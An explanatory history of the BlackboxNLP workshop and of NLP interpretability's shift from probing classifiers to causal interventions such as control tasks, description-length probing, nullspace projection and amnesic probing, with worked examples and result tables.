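# The BlackboxNLP community and the move from probing to intervention methods

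## The first BlackboxNLP workshop and what a probing study claims

BlackboxNLP is a workshop for researchers who study what neural networks for language represent and compute. It has met since 2018 at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP). The name refers to a common complaint that a neural network's input and output are easy to see, but the millions of numbers between them are unlabelled. Many early studies in this community trained a small classifier to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun, and reported how often it was right. Over the next five years, more and more studies instead changed the numbers and measured the effect on the network's output. The two kinds of experiment answer different questions, and it is hard to understand why researchers moved to the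 second without knowing what the first could establish.

The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018 at EMNLP, a large annual NLP conference. Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University organised it with Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University. All three worked in cognitive science departments, which helps explain why the programme contained so much linguistics and psychology. In their introduction to the proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018), they argued that neural networks had made language and speech systems more accurate but harder to understand. They wanted to bring together researchers who were trying to look inside these networks using ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience.

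The organisers received 76 submissions (their later report gives 75), more than they had expected, and put together a programme of eight talks, 47 posters and three invited lectures. More than 600 people signed up. supernlp's *EMNLP 2018 Thoughts and Notes* (2018), a blog post by people who attended, put attendance at the whole conference at around 2,500, so roughly one attendee in four had registered an interest in the workshop.

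Probing was only part of what they came for. Linzen (2018), in *29.2149, Calls*, the call for papers on a linguists' mailing list, named seven topics, and decoding information from a network's internal states was one of them. After the event Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, sorted the work into four approaches:

- Some researchers manipulated the input and watched performance. Søgaard and colleagues, for instance, found that neural parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, coped worse with text that lacked punctuation than the previous generation of parsers did.
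- Others tested whether they could decode interpretable knowledge from a network's internal states.
- A third group changed the architecture to make its workings easier to explain. Stahlberg and colleagues trained a translation system to produce, along with each translation, a record of which source words it corresponded to.
- The remaining approach used simplified or formal languages. Two teams trained networks to recognise strings of correctly matched brackets, and the networks handled short strings but generalised poorly to strings longer than those in training.

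Giulianelli and colleagues won the best-paper award for a decoding study in which they also altered the network's internal states, so the first workshop already included an intervention experiment.

### How a probing study works

When a network processes a sentence, each layer computes a vector of activations (a list of numbers) for each word. This vector is the word's representation at that layer, and a whole sentence can have one too. A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as part of speech, from a model's frozen representations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traced the method to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups applied it to sentence vectors and to the internal states of translation systems and other networks, under names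 including "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier" and "probing".

*Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) is a good example of a probing study because each step is simple and the results include proper points of comparison. The researchers first trained networks to translate from English, using two million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. The part of each network that read the English sentence had four layers, each of which produced a vector of 500 numbers per word. They then froze the networks, fixing their parameters so that nothing later in the experiment could change them.

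Next they took a different collection of English sentences, in which every word already had a tag, ran these through the frozen network and recorded the vector for each word at each layer. A small classifier with one hidden layer then learned to predict a word's tag from its vector, with no other access to the surrounding words. For part of speech, the researchers trained it on about 38,000 sentences and tested it on another 2,300. Such a study reports accuracy on the test sentences, because a classifier could do well on its training data by memorising it. The researchers repeated this for every layer, both for part-of-speech tags and for a finer set of semantic tags, which separate, for example, the two uses of "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book".

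These are the accuracies for the network that translated into Arabic, with two yardsticks below them:

| What predicts the tag | Part of speech (%) | Semantic tag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 0 (word vectors) | 88.0 | 81.9 |
| Probe on layer 1 | 92.4 | 87.9 |
| Probe on layer 2 | 91.9 | 87.4 |
| Probe on layer 3 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Probe on layer 4 | 92.1 | 88.3 |
| Each word's most frequent tag, no network | 91.95 | 82.00 |
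| A network trained directly on the tags | 95.55 | 91.41 |

The probe's part-of-speech accuracy of 92% is about the same as that of a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. On the semantic task, the probe beats the lookup table by five or six points from layer 1 upwards, so the vectors must carry some information about context that the word alone does not supply. The researchers concluded that higher layers are better for semantics and lower layers tend to be better for part of speech. Their own numbers only weakly support the second conclusion, since the part-of-speech score for French and Spanish was highest at layer 4.

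Belinkov and colleagues explicitly assumed that the classifier's performance reflects the quality of the representation for the task, which let them draw a conclusion about the network from these figures. But "quality" can mean several things, and much of the later argument about probing came from researchers using the word in different senses.

### Decodable, simply encoded, used

Papers up to 2021 used various words for what a good probe score shows, including "quality", "readability" and "extractability", and Belinkov observed that they often didn't define them. Three claims are worth distinguishing.

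The weakest claim is that the property can be decoded, meaning that some function of the vector predicts it better than guessing would. A probe estimates the mutual information between representation and property, which is how much knowing the vector reduces one's uncertainty about the property. The tense of "the dog barked" can be read from its words, so any vector that preserves the words will pass this test, given a powerful enough probe. At the 2018 workshop, Zhang and Bowman reported that even an untrained, randomly initialised network gave quite high accuracy for part of speech, which they attributed to its states preserving the identity of nearby words. Alishahi and colleagues concluded in their report that success with a diagnostic classifier does not automatically prove that the network has learned syntax, because the classifier may have learned it instead.

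A stronger claim is that the model encodes the property in a simple form. Testing this requires a deliberately weak probe, usually a linear one, which can only multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. The study then measures how easy a property is to decode, which is how *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of probing. The translation study illustrates the difference between a property being present and being easy to decode, although its probe was small, not linear. Belinkov and colleagues also trained a network to copy English sentences. It copied them almost perfectly, so it must have kept most of the information in them. Yet a part-of-speech probe on its fourth layer scored 86.9%, five points lower than with the network that translated into Arabic. The information was presumably in the copying network's states,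 but in a form or at a position that the probe could not easily use.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its output depends on the information about the property in the representation. Some early authors inferred use from simple encoding. Hupkes and colleagues, in Belinkov's account, preferred linear probes because a more complex probe might pick up features that the network never uses. This reasoning has some merit, because the next layer of a network typically begins by taking weighted sums of the same numbers, so it could also recover a property that a linear probe can recover. But a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the layer does so, because the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the model's own task plays no part in the score.

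Philosophers have since turned the same distinction into a definition. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) set out three criteria for saying that a network represents a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates two of them: the activations must bear information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. In the rest of this history, "encoding" means what the activations carry, and "use" means what the output depends on.

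### A network with two coordinates

A network can encode information that it doesn't use, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network takes a short sentence as input and has to choose the pronoun that refers back to the subject, "it" or "they". It represents the sentence with two coordinates. The number coordinate is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The tense coordinate is +1 for past and −1 for present. The output depends only on the number coordinate. The network outputs "they" if that coordinate is above zero, and "it" otherwise.

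| Sentence | Number | Tense | Output | Output with tense set to 0 | Output with number set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | −1 | −1 | it | it | it |
| The dog barked | −1 | +1 | it | it | it |
| The dogs bark | +1 | −1 | they | they | it |
| The dogs barked | +1 | +1 | they | they | it |

A tense probe trained on these vectors learns to answer "past" whenever the tense coordinate is positive, and scores 100% on new sentences. A number probe also scores 100%, so the scores don't distinguish the two properties. Setting the tense coordinate to zero in every sentence removes the tense information from the representation but doesn't change any outputs. Setting the number coordinate to zero gives both plural sentences the wrong pronoun. The network therefore encodes tense in the simplest possible form but doesn't use it.

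A small change to the example shows that a property can be decodable without having a simple form. If the second coordinate holds the product of number and tense instead of tense itself, multiplying the two coordinates still recovers the tense. But a linear probe can classify at most three of the four kinds of sentence correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four. A mediocre linear score would therefore be poor evidence that tense is missing.

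Trained networks can behave like the toy. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help those networks choose an answer. A probe still recovered it with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. This is somewhat indirect evidence about whether the networks used tense, because the training task did not require it but the experimenters did not remove it from the vectors to see the effect.

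### Observing a value and setting it

Zeroing a coordinate is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's input, activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. The vocabulary comes from the study of cause and effect, particularly the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. Finding in a shop's records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss is an example of seeing. The question of what would happen to sales if the shop doubled its price is about doing. Past sales alone are not enough to answer it, because earlier price rises may have happened under different conditions.

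In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y given that we observe x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that we set x from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it.

In the toy network, a value can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose the network processes 100 sentences, half of them in the past tense, and 45 of the 50 past-tense sentences have plural subjects, against 5 of the 50 in the present tense. The network then outputs "they" for 90% of past-tense sentences and 10% of present-tense ones, so someone who only observed it would think tense mattered a great deal. But if we set the tense coordinate to "past" in all 100 sentences and leave number unchanged, the network outputs "they" 50 times. It does the same if we set the coordinate to "present" throughout. Tense predicts the pronoun only because tense and number are correlated in these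 sentences. A probe's accuracy is also observational, so even a perfect score doesn't show that setting the value would change the output.

By this definition, some of the 2018 work was already interventional. For example, removing punctuation from a parser's input tests the effect of that change, but it cannot show which internal vector carries the effect. To find that out, researchers have to intervene inside the network.

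The top level of Pearl's hierarchy concerns counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For example, if a network has just output "they" for "the dogs barked", a counterfactual question is whether it would have output "it" if the subject had been singular. In medicine, nobody can find out the answer to such a question directly because, as Pearl noted, one cannot go back and withhold a drug from patients who have already taken it. With a neural network, the experimenter can run the same sentence through the same weights again, change the number coordinate from +1 to −1, and observe the output. The edited vector is a counterfactual representation, the representation as it would have been if one property had been absent or different.

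In the toy example, the experimenter knows which coordinate to overwrite and what value to put there. The translation networks above had 500 unlabeled coordinates per word at every layer, and grammatical number or tense may not be stored in a single one.

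## Control experiments that tested what probe accuracy shows

Researchers who want to overwrite a property in a network first have to find it, and around 2018 they usually did this by training a probe. But a probe is itself trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, so when it reaches 97% accuracy, some of that accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups ran experiments to separate these two sources.

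### Untrained networks

One way to check what probe accuracy shows is to probe an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, the full version of their three-page paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. They used LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and update an internal state as they go. They trained some to translate English into German and others to predict the next word, reproduce the input sentence or generate the sentences around it. The training sets ranged from one million to 63 million sentences. They left another network with its initial random weights.

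A probe with 1,000 hidden units then predicted part-of-speech tags from each network's states. The tags came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text in which annotators had marked every word with one of 45 tags. Zhang and Bowman also varied how much of this labelled text the probe could train on, and that turned out to matter a great deal:

| Labelled data for the probe | Best trained network (%) | Untrained network (%) | Each word's most frequent tag (%) |
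|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 50,000 sentences in the corpus) | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| One tenth | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| One hundredth | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

With all the labels, the untrained network scored within about three points of the best trained network and beat every network trained to reproduce its input. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network fell below the lookup table, while the best trained network lost only about two points. Results were similar on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories.

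Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. The state of an untrained network with random weights still depends on the words it has just read, so a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a state, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. So the trained networks' better tagging scores can't be due to better access to the neighbouring words, and those networks had probably learned something about syntax. But the experiment also shows that a score of 94% means little by itself, because whether training appears to add three points or twenty depends on how many labelled examples the experimenter gives the probe.

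### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and changed the labels. They used ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words. It has a layer of context-free word vectors (layer 0) and two layers above it that use context.

To build a control task, they went through the vocabulary and drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how common the real tags are. They then relabelled the corpus so that every occurrence of a word had its random tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout. Knowing English grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to recognise the word from its vector and remember the tag, and for words that never came up in training it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

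selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are the results for probes on ELMo's first context-sensitive layer (the last column can be a tenth off because of rounding):

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
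| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On real tags, the four probes are almost equally accurate. On random tags, the large probes score more than 20 points higher than the linear one, so they can memorise an arbitrary tag for most of the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, switches off random parts of the probe during training. It did not make the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers more selective, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

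Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first context-sensitive layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. The probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, nearly as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity there was only 20.6.

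Low selectivity shows that a probe could have scored well by memorising, not that it did. There is also a problem with Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe can learn a control task. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a linear probe's control-task score, which was about 76% with the untrained network, 71% with ELMo's first context-sensitive layer and 65% with the second. The probe was the same each time, so these differences must come from the representations, presumably from how clearly they encode word identity.

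*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into the same difficulty with a probe that gets its labels by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective in the study, but the researchers' other tests indicated the opposite. They concluded that control accuracy may not come entirely from the probe, even when the labels are random.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used them in their original form. Other papers adapt them, because a control task tests only for the shortcut its designer had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from successive points in a model's written-out reasoning. A state's position in the chain could partly predict the label, so one of the paper's controls gave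 a random label to each position instead of each word.

### Counting the bits

Zhang and Bowman had to choose how much data to use, and Hewitt and Liang had to choose how large a probe to use. Voita and Titov (2020) wanted a measure that depended less on such choices. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, they asked how many bits it would take to send the labels if the sender and receiver both already had the vectors.

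The cost of sending a label depends on how well the probe predicts it. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits. That is one bit when p is a half, about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. Voita and Titov's simpler method, the online code, then works like this:

1. The sender transmits the labels for the first 0.1% of the data as if all 45 tags were equally likely, which costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, per label.
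2. Sender and receiver each train a probe on those labels. They use the same procedure and the same random starting point, so they end up with identical probes without having to send one.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next portion of labels, which brings the total to 0.2% of the data.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process at 0.4%, 0.8% and so on, roughly doubling each time, until all the labels are across.

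The code length is the sum of these costs:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels in portion i+1 | their vectors, probe trained on portions 1 to i),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion and K the number of possible tags. Nobody actually sends anything, and the experiment only needs the theoretical total. A probe that picks up a general rule from the first thousand labels predicts the rest cheaply. One that has to memorise words goes on paying for each new word until it has seen it. In effect, the online code runs Zhang and Bowman's experiment at ten data sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the labels, and adds up the results.

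Voita and Titov applied minimum description length probing to Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's layer 0, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's word vectors encode random labels better than parts of speech, but code length gives the opposite ranking, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones.

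Layer 0 gives "love" the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so no probe on that layer can get every real tag right. A word's random tag never changes with context, so the probe can eventually learn nearly all the random tags, but it needs many more examples to do so, which makes the code longer. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while the code was longer for the random tags in all ten.

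A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's own weights, led to the same conclusions. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first context-sensitive layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights above layer 0. The code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

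Selectivity and code length don't always agree, though. On Hewitt and Liang's data, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode from the first context-sensitive layer and 115 from the second, so by code length part of speech is easier to extract from the first. Selectivity favours the second because it rises when word identity becomes harder to read, even if the real tags become no easier to read. Code length seems the better measure of how simply a layer encodes part of speech. It remains in use, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

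### The case for the strongest probe

All of this work assumed that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that it can't. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a label T, they said, then the natural quantity is the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

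H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss cannot fall below it, apart from sampling error. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the vectors. For English part-of-speech tags, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. Pimentel and colleagues' best probe on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, left 0.23 bits, so the vectors held at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe would leave more uncertainty and underestimate the information. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because anything the probe can predict from the vectors is information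 in the vectors.

They also objected to control tasks. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising a lot of it.

The second step of the argument poses a problem for everyone who uses probes. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing an input cannot add information about its label. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot hold more information about the tags than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. This is a mild assumption, since two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly.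 Under this assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does.

This proof doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights, as long as its vectors are all distinct. A perfect probe would give the same result for BERT, for the random network and for the sentence itself. We would learn how predictable tags are in English but nothing about the network. So the case for strong probes seems to me sound but self-defeating, because strong probes are the best tool for measuring something we already know.

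Pimentel and colleagues themselves wrote that their result cast doubt on probing as a scientific endeavour. They urged researchers to study "ease of extraction" instead, but did not define it. They pointed out that it could not be defined by counting a probe's layers, because even one hidden layer can represent practically any function if it is large enough.

Pimentel and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how much information representations hold, but the results partly reflected how easily a probe could extract it. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't hold less information than fastText's, because they determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Yet BERT did better on part of speech in only five languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36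 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, while the probe on fastText left 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such impossible results to limited training data.

If ease of extraction is what distinguishes one representation from another, researchers need to report what kind of probe extracted the property easily and how much data it needed. The claim "Layer 1 encodes part of speech better than layer 2" is incomplete without those details. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposed treating accuracy and probe complexity as a trade-off, because researchers can game either one alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that a limited probe can extract the property easily, but not if it means that other representations lack the information.

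### Properties that are useless for the task

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a network needs the properties that a probe can extract from it. For the past-tense experiment described earlier, they selected 69,652 sentence pairs from a collection of 392,702. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular and with pairs whose objects were all singular, and got similar results. For one typical network, probe accuracy on subject number was 78.8% when the network was trained only on singular subjects and 79.5% when it was trained on an equally large mixed sample. For object number, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%. The probe's training and test sentences shared no target words, so it could not have reached these scores by memorising words.

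Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full collection, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network. That is still above the 50% expected from guessing, and past-tense and mixed training again gave nearly equal scores. Crediting the original 82.5% to the sentence-pair task would therefore be a mistake, because it mostly reflected the word vectors.

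The rules for identifying tense matched the benchmark's labels on about 89% of sentences, so some present-tense pairs probably got into the past-tense data. An artificial task avoided this problem. The network received two strings of letters and had to classify whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings, after the first letter, where it did not affect the answer. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe still correctly identified whether a string contained a *c* 90.3% of the time. Networks with smaller internal states retained less of this irrelevant information.

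Ravichander and colleagues also tried to train the network to discard the *c* by penalising it whenever a second classifier could detect the letter. If the network could still do its task without the *c*, that would show it didn't need the letter. But a fresh classifier still found the *c* at every penalty they tried. The procedure also produces a different network, so it doesn't test what the original one does with the information.

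None of these studies changed the activations of a trained network and measured the effect on its output, so none directly measured whether a network used the probed property. In the letter task, the perfect score is good indirect evidence that the *c* did not affect the answers. There is no such evidence for tense, because the past-tense networks got only about 65% of pairs right, and some of their answers may have depended on tense even though it could not help them. Ravichander and colleagues named interventions on representations as a promising next step. Amnesic probing is one such intervention, which removes a property from the vectors and then runs the rest of the network.

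## Experiments that edit or remove what a probe finds

The weights of a trained probe define a direction in representation space, and moving a vector along that direction changes the probe's prediction. If the network's output also changes as expected for a change in the probed property, this is evidence that the network uses that property.

The best paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop contained an experiment of this kind. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Their test set had 41 natural sentences with at least three words between the subject and its verb, plus nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 78.1% of the natural sentences and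 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

Probes trained on the network's states could predict the verb's number, but they did worse on sentences where the network went on to choose the wrong verb. The difference was already there at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so the researchers intervened at that point:

1. They stopped the network just after it had read the subject.
2. A probe predicted the verb's number from the network's state, and they compared the prediction with the correct answer.
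3. They computed the gradient of the probe's error, which shows how to change each number in the state to make the error smaller, and took a step in that direction.
4. The network then read the rest of the sentence starting from the altered state.

For the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited network gave the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher score than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the correction, "suggests" scored higher (−5.69 against −6.44). Accuracy rose to 85.4% on the natural sentences and 75.6% on the nonsense ones. Probes on later words also became more accurate, so the effect of the edit persisted as the network processed the rest of the sentence.

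The experimenters supplied the right answer, so this isn't a practical way to improve a language model, but it does show that the probe had found something that affects the output. The effect is smaller than it looks from the percentages, which correspond to 35 natural sentences instead of 32, and 279 nonsense sentences instead of 261. Giulianelli and colleagues also didn't compare their correction with an equally large change in a random direction, a control that became standard in later work.

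### Projecting a property out

Researchers can also try to delete a property, rather than push it towards a chosen value, to find out whether a network needs it at all. The method that made this popular, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), came from research on bias. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to remove information such as gender from text representations, so that a classifier making hiring decisions, for example, could not rely on it. INLP trains a linear probe for the property, removes the direction the probe uses from every vector, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

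For a probe with two classes, one round takes a line of arithmetic. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a representation, the edited vector is

h′ = h − (w·h) w.

Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The product w·h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so we subtract 2w = (1.2, 1.6) and get h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product of w and h′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the same is true of every other vector after the edit. The probe now gives every word the same score. (The vectors for which a probe's weighted sums are all zero form its null space, hence the name.)

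One round is often not enough. The vector (1, 3) becomes (−0.8, 0.6), which still differs from (0.8, −0.6). If the two words have different labels, a new probe can separate them along the remaining direction. A second round would remove that direction too, but then every vector in this two-dimensional example would be (0, 0), and all other information would be lost.

Real representations have many more directions that can be removed. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors labelled as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. A linear probe's accuracy at telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from the data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. But INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and a probe with one hidden layer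 still recovered gender 85.0% of the time after all 35 rounds.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. BERT is trained largely to fill in hidden words, so word prediction is its main task. The researchers removed a property from the vector that the last layer computed for each word, then passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts the word.

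They did this for six properties: dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject), fine-grained part of speech, coarse part of speech, named-entity labels (such as person or place), whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one.

Any large edit to a vector might hurt prediction, whatever information it removes, so "Amnesic Probing" included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage as removing the property, there was no evidence that the model used the property. The second attached a short vector representing the correct label to each edited representation and retrained the final prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing label was enough to explain the damage. The paper calls this a selectivity control, though it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

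These are the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before any edit, it got 94% of words right.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word prediction after (%) | After random removal (%) | With labels restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
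| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Some figures in the last column exceed 94% because attaching labels and retraining also improved the unedited network, by three or four points.

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing it lowered performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five, and restoring the labels reversed the drop. The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is much weaker because it rests on a five-point gap between two badly damaged networks. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and INLP removed 738 directions (some of which may overlap), so even random removal left the network barely working.

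Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Before any edit, BERT predicted 57% of words correctly. Removing coarse part of speech reduced this to 33.3%, while random removal reduced it to 54.6%. For dependency labels, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.67%, which by the researchers' rule is no evidence that BERT uses this information.

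Breaking the part-of-speech result down by word type makes it more convincing. With the word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but by only about nine points on nouns. This makes sense because knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction narrows the choice to a handful, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. The edited network often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged, sometimes replacing "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

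The paper's best-known claim is that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (the paper prints 8.5, presumably 0.085 multiplied by 100, with a p-value of 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with six data points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a real relationship.

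The result also depends on how one measures probing success. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy in the table, but always guessing the most common label already scores 86.1%, so the probe adds only seven points. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that guess, the correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. That isn't significant either, but it gives little reason to think that probing success and the drop are unrelated.

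The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that high probe accuracy does not guarantee the model uses the information. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. This conclusion applies only to the last layer. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, predictions got worse, so BERT may finish using this information before the last layer.

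The experiments on earlier layers also showed a limit of INLP. With the word visible, the researchers removed coarse part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn. Probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring 6 to 13 points below normal. The information must have survived in a form that linear probes could not detect, or in something INLP did not edit, and later layers made it linearly readable again.

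### Setting a property to another value

Deleting a property shows whether its absence matters, but not whether the network responds correctly to its value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, using sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb should be "is", because its subject is "skater". A network that wrongly treated the blank as part of the clause "the officers love" should prefer "are". So if BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, changing its representation to mark the blank as inside the clause should produce more of these errors.

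Their method, AlterRep, starts with INLP, which they used to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. AlterRep keeps the rest of the vector and sets its component along each of these directions to a chosen sign:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w  (inside the clause)

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w  (outside the clause)

Here h_N is what remains of h after INLP, the sum runs over the eight directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. In the two-dimensional example, h_N is (0.8, −0.6) and w·h is 2. With α = 1, h⁻ is (0.8, −0.6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), the mirror image of the original vector. Its dot product with w is −2 instead of +2.

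The sentences used to find the directions contained only past-tense verbs. Except for "was" and "were", English past-tense verbs have the same form in singular and plural, so the edit was unlikely to change grammatical number directly.

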